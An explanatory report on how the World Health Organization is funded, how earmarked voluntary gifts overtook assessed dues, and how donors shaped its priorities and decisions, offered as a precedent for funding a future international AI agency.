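# The World Health Organization's funding and accountability as a precedent for international AI bodies

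## How is the WHO paid for, and why did gifts overtake dues?

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. Governments founded it in 1948 to be the "directing and coordinating authority on international health work". It sets health standards, advises health ministries and coordinates the response when a disease crosses borders. It pays for few health services itself, but it ships emergency supplies and runs donor-funded programmes. It has its headquarters in Geneva, six regional offices with considerable autonomy, and staff in countries around the world (KFF, *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*, 2026).

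The WHO's highest body is the World Health Assembly, which meets every May. Each member state has one vote, whatever its size or wealth. The Assembly sets priorities, approves a budget every two years and chooses the Director-General, who runs the staff. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus has held that post since 2017 and is in his second five-year term. A 34-member Executive Board prepares proposals for the Assembly and helps carry out its plans. The states of each region take turns designating the Board's members, who have technical qualifications in health.

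The WHO's membership count is currently disputed. It was usually given as 194. The United States declared its withdrawal complete in January 2026, so KFF counts 193. Argentina has also announced that it is leaving, which would make 192. However, the WHO's constitution has no exit clause, and the Assembly has accepted neither departure. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO*, reported that the United States reserved a right to leave when it joined, on condition that it first paid what it owed, and that it has not paid for 2024 and 2025. A former legal counsel of the WHO told Sassmannshausen that the UN will probably go on listing both countries as members, which would keep the count at 194.

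### Dues, gifts and budgets

Members pay dues, known as assessed contributions. The UN General Assembly agrees a scale for them, based mainly on national income. The scale has a floor, and a ceiling of 22% of all dues, which the United States paid for many years. *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023) gives the American bill for 2022–23 as $219.3 million and that of Belize as $9,970. The WHO may spend dues on any work that the World Health Assembly has approved.

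Everything that a state, foundation, company or other body chooses to give on top is a gift, or voluntary contribution. Most gifts come with earmarking, a donor's condition that the money go to a stated programme, place or project. The WHO sorts gifts by how much freedom they leave it:

- Core gifts carry no conditions. Together with dues they make up the WHO's flexible funding, the money it can allocate itself. They were 6.6% of gifts in 2022–23.
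- Thematic gifts go to a broad theme, such as universal health coverage, and leave some choice within it. They were 6%.
- Specified gifts go to a particular programme, and the WHO must spend them by a set date. They were 87%.

WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025) shows a slight improvement, but it depends on one government. Core gifts came to $277 million out of $2.86 billion for the WHO's own programmes, or nearly 10%, and the United Kingdom alone gave $189 million, more than two-thirds of those core gifts. Thematic gifts fell to $41 million, about 1.4%. The United States, the largest government donor that year with $447 million, gave nothing in either category. Gifts also create considerable paperwork. Iwunna and colleagues note that the WHO signed 1,300 separate gift agreements in 2021.

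All this money goes into a two-year budget with four parts. The base budget pays for the core programmes at headquarters and in the regions and countries. The other parts cover emergency operations and appeals, polio eradication, and a group of special programmes. For 2026–27 the Assembly approved $6.2 billion in total, including $4.2 billion for the base budget. Gifts pay for much of the base budget as well as the other parts. In a January 2025 report on the 2024–25 budget, the WHO expected 60% of the base budget to depend on highly earmarked gifts.

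Budget figures can also mislead because each two-year period ends up with two totals. The Assembly approves a budget in advance, and donors send more when emergencies happen. The total for 2022–23 rose from the $6.1 billion first approved to $10.4 billion by the end, largely because of COVID-19 and polio money, according to KFF. Dues do not grow in an emergency, so their share shrinks in the years when the WHO is in the news.

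This is why published figures for the share of dues differ so much. The calculated rows below start from the original figure for 2024–25 dues, $1,148 million, in WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025). Members had raised dues by 20% for that period and have since approved another 20% increase for 2026–27, so dues were about $957 million in 2022–23 and are about $1,378 million in 2026–27.

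| Dues as a share | Period | Share of what | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9% (loosely, 10%) | 2022–23 | Final total budget, $10.4 billion | Calculated from WHO and KFF figures |
| 12% | 2020–21 | Final total budget, $8.0 billion | Iwunna and colleagues |
| 16% | 2020–21 | Approved total budget, $5.84 billion | WHO |
| Under 20% | Recent years | Total budget | WHO |
| About 22% | 2026–27 | Approved total budget, $6.2 billion | Calculated from WHO and KFF figures |
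| About a third | 2026–27 | Base budget, $4.2 billion | Calculated from WHO and WHO figures |

The last two rows cover the same money. Both are also optimistic because they assume that every member pays. By May 2025 the WHO had cut the dues it expected for 2024–25 from $1,148 million to $887 million, a drop close to the total dues billed to the United States for those two years.

The mix-up matters most when people judge reform. In 2022 members agreed to raise dues until they cover half of the base budget by 2030. Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget* describes this as a rise from 16% to 50% of the "core budget", but the 16% is a share of the approved total and the 50% is a share of the base, so the comparison makes the rise look steeper than it is. KFF misstates the target as half of the whole programme budget, which is much more ambitious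 than the goal members set.

### How gifts overtook dues

The WHO's founders don't seem to have planned for gifts to overtake dues. In 1971 dues supplied $75 million of its budget of about $100 million, according to Global Health Watch's *Money Talks at the World Health Organization* (2018), a chapter from an activist report critical of donor influence. Another paper, *Strengthening the COVID-19 pandemic response, global leadership, and international cooperation*, puts the share at 62% for the same year. Iwunna and colleagues give three-quarters for the 1970s, so the higher figure is probably more accurate, though only approximate.

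Three-quarters of the remaining $25 million came from other UN agencies, such as the UN Development Programme. All other donors together gave about $6 million, or 6% of the budget. In 1971, governments that wanted to fund a particular health programme did not usually do so by giving money to the WHO.

By 1986–87 dues had reached $543 million and other income $437 million, so dues still supplied 55%. Other income overtook dues around 1990. Global Health Watch's chapter *Financing the WHO* dates the change to 1988–89, while a 1996 study in *Health Policy*, whose abstract the chapter reproduces, dates it to 1990–91. The two dates may not conflict, since the chapter compares resources and the study compares spending, and agencies often spend a gift some time after they receive it.

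The 1996 study also found that donor governments had supplied 80% of the gifts for the activities it examined, and that ten countries in Europe, North America and Japan had supplied about 90% of that share. The combined share from UN funds and the World Bank had fallen to about 6%. Rich governments made the WHO dependent on gifts before the big foundations arrived, so the common picture of private philanthropists buying up a public agency is wrong about the order of events.

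The same governments were holding down dues. In 1980 the Assembly voted for zero real growth, which meant that from the 1982–83 budget onwards dues could rise only to offset inflation and exchange-rate changes. In 1993 it adopted zero nominal growth, which removed those adjustments too. With inflation at 2% a year, a budget frozen in nominal terms buys 18% less after ten years and a third less after twenty.

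In practice, the regular budget, the part that dues paid for, began losing purchasing power before 1993. WHO's *Proposed budget 2000-2001* (1999) compared the budgets the Assembly had approved since 1988 with what zero real growth would have required. The regular budget rose from $609 million to $843 million over twelve years, but it lost 21% of its purchasing power against that standard because the Assembly kept allowing too little for rising costs and a weak dollar. Over ten of those years, WHO cut the number of posts on that budget from 2,889 to 2,617.

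Gifts had already overtaken dues before the 1993 freeze, so the freeze can't have been the cause, though some accounts come close to saying it was. According to the 1996 study, the real value of gifts rose by more than 60% between 1984–85 and 1992–93, or about 6% a year. If gifts had grown at that pace from their 1986–87 level while dues stayed steady in real terms, the two would have been equal in about four years. The milder freeze of 1980 was enough by itself, given that donors were willing to pay for more health work so long as they did it outside the regular budget. The 1993 freeze then kept dues from recovering. *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization and the political economy* (Reddy, Mazhar and Lencucha, 2018) gives the share of dues as 46% in 1990 and 21% in 2016–17.

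### Who wanted the freezes

Global Health Watch attributes the 1980 vote to pressure that donors, led by the United States, applied across the UN system. Notes by the People's Health Movement, an activist network, attribute the 1993 vote to American insistence. Both sources are partisan, but American government records make the motive fairly clear. The United States was paying a quarter of the dues but had only one vote. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the UN, told Congress that countries contributing more than 85% of the UN's budget regularly voted against that budget and lost.

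Congress responded in 1985 with the Kassebaum Amendment. From fiscal year 1987, it capped American payments at 20% of an agency's dues-funded budget unless the agency gave members votes on budget matters in proportion to their contributions. GAO's *Implications of Reductions in U.S. Funding* (1986), a briefing from Congress's audit office, reported that the United States owed $136 million of the WHO's $544 million budget for 1986–87. The WHO expected to lose $27 million to the amendment and another $8 million to a deficit-reduction law, together about a quarter of what the United States owed. State Department officials told the auditors that they saw little chance of the UN adopting weighted voting. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials Cheer Adoption of Fiscal Reform by United Nations*, Senator Nancy Kassebaum later indicated that a budget committee under strong donor influence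 would satisfy her.

A large member can attach conditions to its dues, as well as to its gifts, by paying late or paying less than it owes. According to the GAO briefing, when the State Department divided its deficit cuts among international agencies in 1986, it cut less from those it considered responsive to American interests. The WHO lost 4.3%, while the agencies for civil aviation and atomic energy lost 2.15%. The WHO's Director-General believed that Washington had singled his agency out, which the State Department denied. In 1989, the WHO collected only 70% of the dues it was owed, according to Global Health Watch.

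American pressure continued after the Cold War. Mackey and Novotny describe the Helms-Biden legislation of 1999, which made US funding for the UN conditional on reforms and on a lower American share of dues. In 2005 a congressman from New Jersey offered an amendment that would have made it US policy to enforce zero nominal growth in dues at every UN agency (Congressional Record, 2005).

Still, the United States has only one vote at the Assembly and could not freeze dues alone. Reddy and colleagues found that members in general were reluctant to raise them. Margaret Chan, Director-General until 2017, said that the case for more funding was "hard to sell" to parliaments and the public, and complained that members did not behave like shareholders. When the UN General Assembly voted for higher UN dues in the early 2000s, the World Health Assembly kept its own freeze. Part of the reason may be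 that health ministries usually pay the WHO's dues and also send many of the people who vote on them.

### The rules that let donors attach purposes

The freezes left the WHO short of money. Governments had already settled, with much less argument, whether the replacement money would come with conditions. The political scientist Erin Graham has traced how they did so.

The UN took voluntary money almost from the beginning. From 1951 the WHO received a share of the UN's Expanded Programme of Technical Assistance. Governments chose how much to give to the programme, but its rules prohibited earmarking, so a UN board decided which agencies and projects would get the money. This began to change in the 1960s, when countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden offered extra contributions for particular purposes and the UN changed its rules to accept them (Graham, 2024, *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism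 at the United Nations*).

Nobody involved appears to have thought of this as a transfer of power. The Dutch and the Swedes liked the UN and wanted it to do more. Graham argued in an earlier article, *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations*, that one should expect this, because governments that want an organisation to grow have a reason to make giving attractive, which they can do by letting donors keep some control. Governments that wanted to restrain the UN later adopted the same rules, and conditional money went from supplementing unconditional money to substituting for it. The UN's supporters had thus created the rules that others used to constrain it. I find this the most convincing part of her account, since it explains why no one fought the rules at the time.

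The WHO's constitution did little to stop gifts from overtaking dues. Article 57 lets the agency accept a gift if the donor's conditions are consistent with its objectives and policies, a test that almost any disease programme passes. Because the article screens gifts one at a time, it doesn't prevent acceptable gifts from adding up to a lopsided total. Daugirdas (2021), in *Funding Global Governance*, points out more broadly that formal rules have left gifts to international organisations largely unregulated, and she argues for rules to regulate them.

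By 1994, according to M'ikanatha and Welliver (2021), in *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era*, donors preferred to pay for free-standing programmes inside the WHO, with donors sitting on the management committees. The Assembly has since regained some formal control. Since the 2014–15 budget, it has approved the whole budget, including gifts, rather than only the part that dues covered. But if no donor wants to pay for an approved budget line, the WHO has to find the money from its small flexible share or leave the work undone.

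Graham (2015), in *Money and multilateralism*, concludes that restricted gifts move decisions about money from the membership as a whole to individual donors, and that the UN has become "increasingly bilateral" as a result. The shift has happened across the UN system, where donors earmarked 61% of the total budget of $60 billion in 2021. A problem specific to the WHO cannot explain a change in so many agencies, although some donors surely do bypass the WHO's regular budget because they lack confidence in the organization, an explanation that Reddy and colleagues also record.

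### The payer's choice

A state that pays 22% of the dues has one vote in 194, or about half of one per cent. That is its formal say over how the WHO spends any extra dollar it gives without conditions, but if it earmarks the dollar, it alone decides what the money is for.

Counting only votes exaggerates how much control a state gains by earmarking, because large payers also have informal influence and members agree about a good deal. Suppose the WHO would have spent 60 cents of this state's unconditional dollar on things the state wanted anyway. Earmarking the dollar then gains the state 40 cents' worth of control, which is a weaker incentive but still an incentive.

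Suppose there are ten such donors, each with $10 million to give, who all sincerely want a flexible agency. The numbers here are invented to show the logic. A flexible dollar is worth 60 cents to each donor, because they all benefit from an agency that can move money to an unexpected outbreak. An earmarked dollar is worth a full dollar to the donor who gives it and 10 cents to each of the others. The table shows the value to one donor, in millions of dollars.

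| | The other nine give flexibly | The other nine earmark |
|---|---|---|
| This donor gives flexibly | 60 | 15 |
| This donor earmarks | 64 | 19 |

This donor gains 4 by earmarking, whatever the others do. The same is true for all ten, so they all earmark, and each ends up with 19 instead of a possible 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen without any donor being cynical, and asking donors to loosen their conditions will not do much, because a donor who agrees while the others still earmark drops from 19 to 15.

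Dues avoid the problem because they bind every member at once. If the Assembly raises dues by $100 million, the state that owes 22% pays $22 million and the other members pay $78 million. At 60 cents of value per dollar, that state gets $60 million worth of work for its $22 million. If it earmarked the $22 million instead, it would get $22 million worth. The state does better with higher dues as long as it gets more than 22 cents of value from the average dollar the WHO spends.

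The biggest payer led the campaign to freeze dues, although on this arithmetic it should have been fairly keen on them. The arithmetic may leave out two things. Other governments might pay their higher dues by cutting their gifts, so the extra $78 million would not all be new money. A state may also think some of the WHO's work is harmful and count it as a loss. Bayram and Graham's *Financing the United Nations* gives evidence that such disagreement matters, drawing on two experiments and a study of American funding of the UN from 1945 to the 1980s. It found that a state is more likely to choose voluntary funding when its preferences differ from those of the governing majority, and more likely to pay through mandatory dues when they agree. Policy differences were especially important to the recent growth in earmarking. Gifts are also convenient, because a government can announce them at home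 and decline to renew them.

Earmarking gives donors somewhat less control than the table implies. If a donor puts a lot of money into one programme, the WHO can move its flexible funds from that programme to neglected ones, and Global Health Watch reports that it does fill gaps this way. But the WHO has so little flexible money that it can only partly offset donors' choices. The United Kingdom was unusual in leaving nearly four-fifths of the $240 million it gave in 2024 free of conditions. The other governments on the list mostly did what the table predicts.

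Graham argues that equal votes in a UN body do little for poor countries when that body doesn't allocate most of the money. Rich countries also have little reason to complain about being outvoted, since they decide how most of their contributions are used.

The WHO comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because governments may soon face the same choice between dues and gifts. Various people have proposed an international AI agency, a permanent intergovernmental body that would assess advanced AI, set standards for it or inspect it. No such agency exists yet, so its founders could still write the funding rules before anyone has an interest in keeping existing ones. The UN already has some smaller AI bodies, including a scientific panel of 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. These bodies have relied on gifts from the start, whereas the WHO ran mainly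 on dues for its first few decades.

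## Did earmarked money change what the WHO works on?

Earmarked money changed what the WHO works on, though probably by less than the most often quoted figures suggest. Donors' conditions pushed the agency towards infectious disease, especially polio and vaccines. Its work on non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, stayed small. It is hard to know what the WHO would have done with unconditional money, or how much donors would have given without the conditions.

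### How a condition becomes a priority

Most programmes that the World Health Assembly approves still need donors to pay for them, and those without a keen donor rely on whatever flexible funding the WHO can spare. A programme with a keen donor can hire people and run projects, and the experience it gains makes it an easy choice for the next grant. Stuckler, King and colleagues (2008), in *WHO's budgetary allocations and burden of disease*, called this kind of pattern self-sustaining, because donors and agencies build up expertise in an area and tend to keep paying for it.

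During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the WHO received about $2.2 billion more in 2020–21 than the Assembly had approved, an increase of over a third. Most of the extra went to polio eradication and emergency work, which donors had an obvious reason to fund in a pandemic. According to Iwunna and colleagues, none of it went to the base budget, which covers the WHO's core programmes.

The WHO's flexible funding is scarcest at the country level. In a document making the case for investment in the agency, the WHO reported that flexible funding made up 10.2% of the money for country-level work midway through 2020–21. It also said that earmarked contributions had traditionally given less support to universal health coverage and the promotion of healthier populations.

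Time-limited gifts also tend to pay for short-term jobs. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya report in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?* (2024) that assessors of UN Women, the UN agency for women's rights, linked its many short-term appointments to its reliance on earmarked money. Such contracts make it harder for an organisation to change priorities, because a manager can't simply move a specialist from tuberculosis to diabetes if a tuberculosis grant pays the salary.

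Meanwhile, the Assembly can keep voting for work that nobody funds. According to Stuckler and colleagues, health ministers had brought it more than 40 resolutions on non-communicable diseases by 2008, with little effect on the budget. Björn Kümmel, a German official who has negotiated over the WHO's finances, told Health Policy Watch that member states keep giving the agency new tasks without fixing its funding.

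Some decisions are made outside the Assembly. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative, for example, is a partnership between the WHO and other agencies and donors, with its own board. *The landscape of public-private partnerships in global health governance* (Shipton, 2025) examined the boards of 73 such health partnerships, including this one, and found that representatives from high-income countries held 69% of the seats. Seat counts are a crude measure of power, and the figure covers all 73 boards together, but this distribution is very different from the Assembly's, where each country has one vote.

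Earmarked money also creates paperwork. In 2016 the WHO wrote 2,301 interim reports and 699 final reports for individual donors, according to figures from UN inspectors that Reinsberg and Siauwijaya cite. That is about a dozen every working day. The UN Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of donor-reporting requirements across the United Nations system* (2017) explains that agencies write such reports on top of those for their governing bodies, and that donors want them in different formats and at different intervals. Staff also spend time raising the money, and teams that compete for the same donors have a reason to keep useful information from one another.

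### Who gave, and on what terms

Iwunna and colleagues built a dataset from the WHO's financial statements and donor lists for 2010–21. Gifts rose from 75% to 88% of the final budget over that period. Rich countries and donors based in them supplied 96% of the gifts at the start and 90% in 2020. The United States gave the most over the whole period, followed by the Gates Foundation and the United Kingdom, though Germany was the top donor in 2020 and 2021.

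The table shows how much freedom the WHO had in spending these gifts. The last row is calculated from the others, and all the figures are approximate because the WHO changed its categories during the decade.

| Kind of gift | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Core (no conditions) | $235 million | $285 million |
| Thematic (some choice within a theme) | $14 million | $480 million |
| Specified and other | $2,649 million | $6,224 million |
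| Core gifts as a share of all gifts | 8% | 4% |

Specified gifts fell from 91% of the total to 89%, but only because the share of thematic gifts grew. The share of gifts with no conditions fell by half.

Governments remained the largest group of donors throughout this period. In its later part, between 2016 and 2020, the share of gifts from philanthropies fell from 24% to 17% and the share from companies fell from 3% to 1%, so neither group caused the growth in earmarking in those years.

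Poorer countries also earmark money for work on infectious disease. Lower-middle-income countries gave almost twice as much as upper-middle-income ones, and they put most of it into outbreak response and an emergency fund. Iwunna and colleagues suggest that these countries may be trying to counter the influence of rich donors. A simpler explanation is that they have more outbreaks to deal with.

### The Gates Foundation's grants

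Jonathan Kennedy, who co-wrote that study, later examined the Gates Foundation's funding of the WHO with Riddhi Thakrar in *Who's leading WHO?* (2025). They sorted the foundation's own list of its grants to the WHO from 2000 to 2024 by disease, health issue and activity. They found 640 grants worth $5.5 billion, according to the journal's publisher, BMJ Group. The foundation supplied 9.5% of the WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023, which made it the second-largest funder.

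The amounts below come from BMJ Group and from CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*, a news report on the study. The categories overlap because most polio work involves vaccines.

| Purpose | Amount | Share of the $5.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All infectious diseases | $4.5 billion | Over 80% |
| Polio | $3.2 billion | Almost 60% |
| Vaccine programmes and related projects | $2.9 billion | Over half |
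| Mosquito-borne diseases, mostly malaria | $296.9 million | 5% |
| Sexually transmitted infections, mostly HIV | $240.2 million | 4% |
| Nutrition | $70.7 million | 1.3% |
| Cervical cancer | $58.5 million | 1.1% |
| Smoking | $51.8 million | 0.9% |
| Health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |

The pattern has been stable. An earlier count by Kennedy and Thakrar, in *The Gates Foundation's grants to the World Health Organization, 1998-2022*, put polio's share at 59.3% and found that every grant was earmarked. Health systems received less than 2% of the rest, so polio doesn't explain all of the imbalance.

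BMJ Group reports that less than 1% of the money in the study went to non-communicable diseases, but cervical cancer and smoking together got 2%. The researchers presumably counted the cervical cancer grants elsewhere, because these mostly paid for work on a virus and the vaccine against it. The exact percentage depends on how one sorts the grants, but non-communicable diseases got very little either way.

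The WHO told CIDRAP that its collaboration with the foundation had saved millions of lives. It added that the partnership had also focused on strengthening health systems, and that building capacity in one area of health can help others. A spokesperson for the foundation said that governments are mainly responsible for funding and leading the WHO, and that the foundation supplies a small share of the WHO's money and hopes this share will shrink.

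Both replies are partly right. Polio workers contribute to general health services, so the 0.7% understates what the grants did for health systems, and 9.5% is a fairly small share of the WHO's revenue. But the foundation supplied 56.5% of the WHO's money for polio eradication in 2022–23, and a donor that pays for over half of a programme has a lot of influence over it, whatever its share of the WHO's total revenue.

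Kennedy and Thakrar blame the foundation less than they blame member states, which for four decades failed to raise dues in line with the WHO's needs. They also accept that a donor's narrow interests do no harm if somebody else pays for the rest, as they think has happened with health systems. The harm comes when no large donor cares about an issue, which leaves what they call a "pocket of poverty" in the budget.

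### Spending and the burden of disease

Checking whether such pockets exist requires looking at the whole budget, as Stuckler and colleagues did for 1994–95 to 2008–09. They sorted the WHO's budget lines into infectious disease, non-communicable disease and injuries, and compared the funding for each with the deaths and disability it caused. Their "infectious" group also includes maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions, which make up about a fifth of the group.

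In 2006–07, 87% of the WHO's budget went to infectious disease, 12% to non-communicable disease and under 1% to injuries. More than a third of the budget paid for things like administration and health policy that belong to no single disease. To calculate the percentages for each group, Stuckler and colleagues assumed that this money was split among the three in the same proportions as the rest. If only the lines that named a disease or risk are counted, infectious disease received 56% of the whole budget. The researchers report that other assumptions left the overall pattern unchanged.

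Most deaths in Africa were from infectious disease, while most in the Western Pacific, which includes China, were from non-communicable disease. Yet the WHO's spending in the two regions in 2004–05 was much the same.

| | Africa | Western Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease, share of WHO money | 96% | 86% |
| Infectious disease, share of deaths | 72% | 14% |
| Non-communicable disease, share of WHO money | 3% | 13% |
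| Non-communicable disease, share of deaths | 21% | 75% |

None of this shows that earmarking was responsible. To test that, Stuckler and colleagues compared the money that member states allocated jointly with the money that donors allocated. Infectious disease got 61% of the dues-funded budget and 91% of the gifts, while non-communicable disease got 38% and 8%. The widest gap was in immunisation and vaccine development, which got $14.3 million from dues and $512.4 million from gifts. Even with vaccines excluded, infectious disease got about 88% of the remaining gifts.

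These shares allow a rough estimate of the possible effect of dues falling from about three-quarters of the budget in the early 1970s to about a quarter by 2008. If dues and gifts had each been spent as they were in 2006–07 throughout that period, infectious disease's share of the budget would have risen from about 69% to about 84%, without any government or donor changing its priorities.

That 15-point estimate of the shift is probably too high, because the WHO uses some of its flexible money to fill the gaps that donors leave. If the WHO had run entirely on dues, it would surely have spent more than $14.3 million of them on immunisation. The dues-funded budget shows what members added to the donors' choices, not what they would have chosen on their own.

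Member states also favoured infectious disease, as does aid in general. *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* classified $332 billion of disease-specific aid from 2000 to 2022 and found that only 2.5% went to non-communicable disease. The WHO's 12% is well above that, though the periods and methods differ. Because donors mostly neglected non-communicable disease everywhere, the WHO's defenders can't easily answer its critics by pointing to other agencies.

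### Polio

Burden of disease is a particularly bad way to judge spending on polio. Air Quality News' *Are donations distracting the World Health Organization from real priorities?* describes polio as having a minimal impact on global health and notes that the world had just 12 cases in 2023. That figure covers only the wild virus, and it is so low because people have spent decades and billions of dollars vaccinating children. A successful eradication campaign will always look expensive per case near the end. One has to judge it by the cases it prevents, including all the future cases that eradication would prevent.

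Stuckler and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with SARS, which justified spending even though its burden at the time was zero. Programs also differ in cost. Vaccination campaigns cost more than a tobacco treaty because they need staff and supplies in every district, while a treaty needs lawyers and meetings. The WHO would therefore spend more on vaccination even if it considered both equally important.

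The World Health Assembly voted to eradicate polio in 1988, twelve years before the Gates Foundation existed. Donors who earmark money for polio are therefore funding a goal that member states chose, although members never voted for polio to take such a large share of the agency's resources.

Polio's share of the WHO's funding varies, but a rough estimate is possible for 2020–21, when the foundation gave the WHO $752 million. If three-fifths of this went to polio, as usual, and the foundation supplied the same share of all polio money as in 2022–23, then polio accounted for about $800 million, or a tenth of everything the WHO received.

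The dependence worried member states well before the pandemic. In 2017 the Assembly noted "with great concern" how much the WHO relied on the polio initiative's money, and it asked the Director-General to plan for a decline in that money. This was difficult because in many countries the workers paid from polio grants had become part of the general health system and also did a lot of other work.

The review *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* reports that as the WHO began preparing for a world without polio, it and the UN children's agency UNICEF cut the number of polio staff in countries, including people who had been strengthening health systems. The polio eradication initiative also reduced its funding for some polio-free countries where routine vaccination and disease surveillance were still weak. It expected lower-middle-income governments to take over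 the costs, but few did. Outbreaks followed in places such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria, and the initiative had to put substantial resources back in.

Weak health services and other problems contributed to those outbreaks, so the cuts don't fully explain them. But the case shows a flaw in paying for general health work through a grant for one disease. The grant is supposed to end once the disease is gone, when countries will still need vaccinators and surveillance. An evaluation submitted to the Assembly in 2022 concluded that sustaining these functions depended largely on flexible and predictable funding, which the WHO lacked.

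### Does earmarking make agencies work worse?

An agency with lopsided priorities could still do good work on each of them. Two studies examined the quality of the work, looking at other agencies and at international agencies in general.

*Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) compared earmarked projects with others, using 7,571 projects approved between 1990 and 2020 by the World Bank, three regional development banks and a UN fund for agriculture. At the World Bank, evaluators rated the bank's own performance only 0.06 points lower on earmarked projects, on a scale from 1 to 6. But earmarked projects were about 1.5 times as expensive to supervise.

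Donors might earmark money for projects that were going to be difficult anyway, which would make earmarking look worse than it is. Heinzel and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing types of loan that attract more or less earmarked money, and got similar results. Outside the World Bank, the drop in ratings was statistically significant at the African Development Bank but not at the other three agencies, one of which had slightly better ratings for earmarked projects. The World Bank ratings that dropped measured how well the bank had done its part. The researchers found no clear effect on whether its projects achieved their aims.

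Reinsberg and Siauwijaya compared 32 whole agencies, using 64 assessments by a network of donor governments. Agencies that relied more on earmarked money scored worse on planning, management and learning from results. A one-standard-deviation increase in earmarking went with a drop of over a third of a standard deviation in these scores. Again, there was no significant link between earmarking and the results the agencies achieved. With so few agencies, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on results.

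The two studies suggest that earmarking makes an agency more expensive and harder to run, but that staff mostly deliver the projects anyway. Neither study can settle the question for the WHO, because much of its work is setting standards and giving advice rather than running projects. The studies also don't cover work that agencies never got round to doing. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya cite research that found humanitarian agencies responded more slowly to emergencies when they had no flexible money to start with, and project ratings would not show that delay.

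In return for the extra cost, donors can tell their parliaments and auditors what their money achieved. They couldn't do this if the money went into a common pool, where nobody can trace a single country's contribution. Donors seem rarely to ask whether this information is worth spending 50% more on supervision.

### Would the money have come without conditions?

The best defence of earmarking is that the WHO would have had less money without it. Heinzel and colleagues found that across development agencies, unconditional funding stayed roughly stable after 1990 while earmarked funding grew. On this view, donors added programmes to the WHO without taking anything away, and non-communicable disease received a smaller share of a larger budget.

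But stable funding doesn't prove that donors would have refused to pay more without conditions. Heinzel and colleagues leave that question open, and Graham's history of UN funding suggests that conditional money came to replace unconditional money. At the WHO, the freezes on dues also left less money for programmes without donors, which could fall behind other programmes even if nobody cut their budgets.

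The answer also depends on the programme. In 2006–07, $8 of every $100 in gifts went to non-communicable disease and $91 to infectious disease. If donors had dropped their conditions and the WHO had spent the gifts as it spent its dues, 38% would have gone to non-communicable disease. For that work to break even, donors would have had to keep giving $21 of every original $100, or $40 if the WHO put only 20% into it. Work on infectious disease would have lost money in every case, because even the full $100 would have brought it only $61.

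So the defence is strong for polio and vaccines, and for anyone who thinks these are the best use of the money. It is weak for neglected programmes, which could have gained from flexible funding even if most of the gifts had disappeared.

### What spending data can show about influence

The grant data show what donors paid for, but not whether a donor changed anyone's mind. If the WHO's staff already wanted to eradicate polio, a polio grant helped them do it, but it looks the same in the accounts as a grant that pulled them away from something else. Staff may also drop an idea because they expect no donor to fund it, and the grant data would not record that.

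The data can also miss influence. The Gates Foundation funds bodies such as Gavi, a partnership that buys vaccines for poorer countries, which then give money to the WHO. Iwunna and colleagues point out that nobody has fully traced these indirect flows. The foundation also built up regular cooperation over fifteen years with the British, French and German governments, which fund the WHO, according to de Bengy Puyvallée et al. (2025). Organisations in the United Kingdom alone received over $3.5 billion from the foundation between 1997 and 2024. If this cooperation or these grants ever persuaded a British minister to fund vaccines through the WHO, the WHO's books would record the money as a British gift. The grants show that the foundation had the means to influence such a decision, but they don't prove that it did.

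Interviews can reveal more about motives, but researchers have done few. Iwunna and colleagues cite one study, *Financing the World Health Organization* by Daugirdas and Burci (2019), which drew on interviews with 20 current and former WHO staff. It found that donors preferred concrete, measurable results. That preference would favour vaccinating children, who can be counted, over advising a ministry on its hospitals, even if no donor opposed the hospital work.

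The American withdrawal may be a better test of whether earmarked money changed what the WHO works on. Health Policy Watch's *Want to Become the Next WHO Director-General?* reports that by early 2026 the WHO had lost a quarter of its staff and still had a gap of about $640 million in its two-year budget. If the programmes that the United States used to fund shrink much more than the rest, donors' money determined their size. If the WHO instead spreads the cuts according to the Assembly's priorities, members have kept more control than the grant data suggest.

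## Have funders swayed the WHO's technical judgements?

A donor who pays for polio vaccination changes what the WHO works on, but not necessarily what it concludes about polio. It would be more serious if donors could change its conclusions, such as a recommended limit on sugar, a finding that a chemical causes cancer, or a decision that an outbreak is an international emergency. Governments rely on these judgements because they assume the WHO based them on the evidence.

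Funders and industries have tried to sway the WHO's technical judgements, but there is little evidence that they have changed the findings of expert panels. They have had more success with decisions that governments make by vote, and some kinds of influence would leave no record.

### Two threats that worked

Funders' clearest successes concerned Israel and the Palestinians rather than health. In May 1982, a group of African and Asian states proposed a resolution on health in the Israeli-occupied territories. The Indian official who chaired the debate recalled in The Tribune (*When America's exit from WHO was averted*) that the American delegate said his government would stop its funding and leave unless the sponsors deleted certain text. The chairman spent the rest of the day rewriting the resolution and taking it round the delegations, and the meeting adopted it the next morning without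 opposition.

In 1989 the Palestine Liberation Organization applied to join the WHO as a full member state. The United States threatened to stop paying its dues if the Assembly agreed. Those dues were then $75–80 million a year, a quarter of the total. Hiroshi Nakajima, the Director-General, told members that losing the money would be "a bigger danger than AIDS". They voted 83 to 47 to put off the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Health Agency Averts Crisis, Postpones Its Decision on PLO*.

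Many Western governments also denied that Palestine was a state, so money was not the only reason. There was financial pressure on both sides, and members voted by secret ballot partly so that poorer countries need not fear losing Arab aid. But the head of the WHO argued mainly on budget grounds, which makes it hard to doubt that the threat mattered.

### Essential medicines and the unpaid dues

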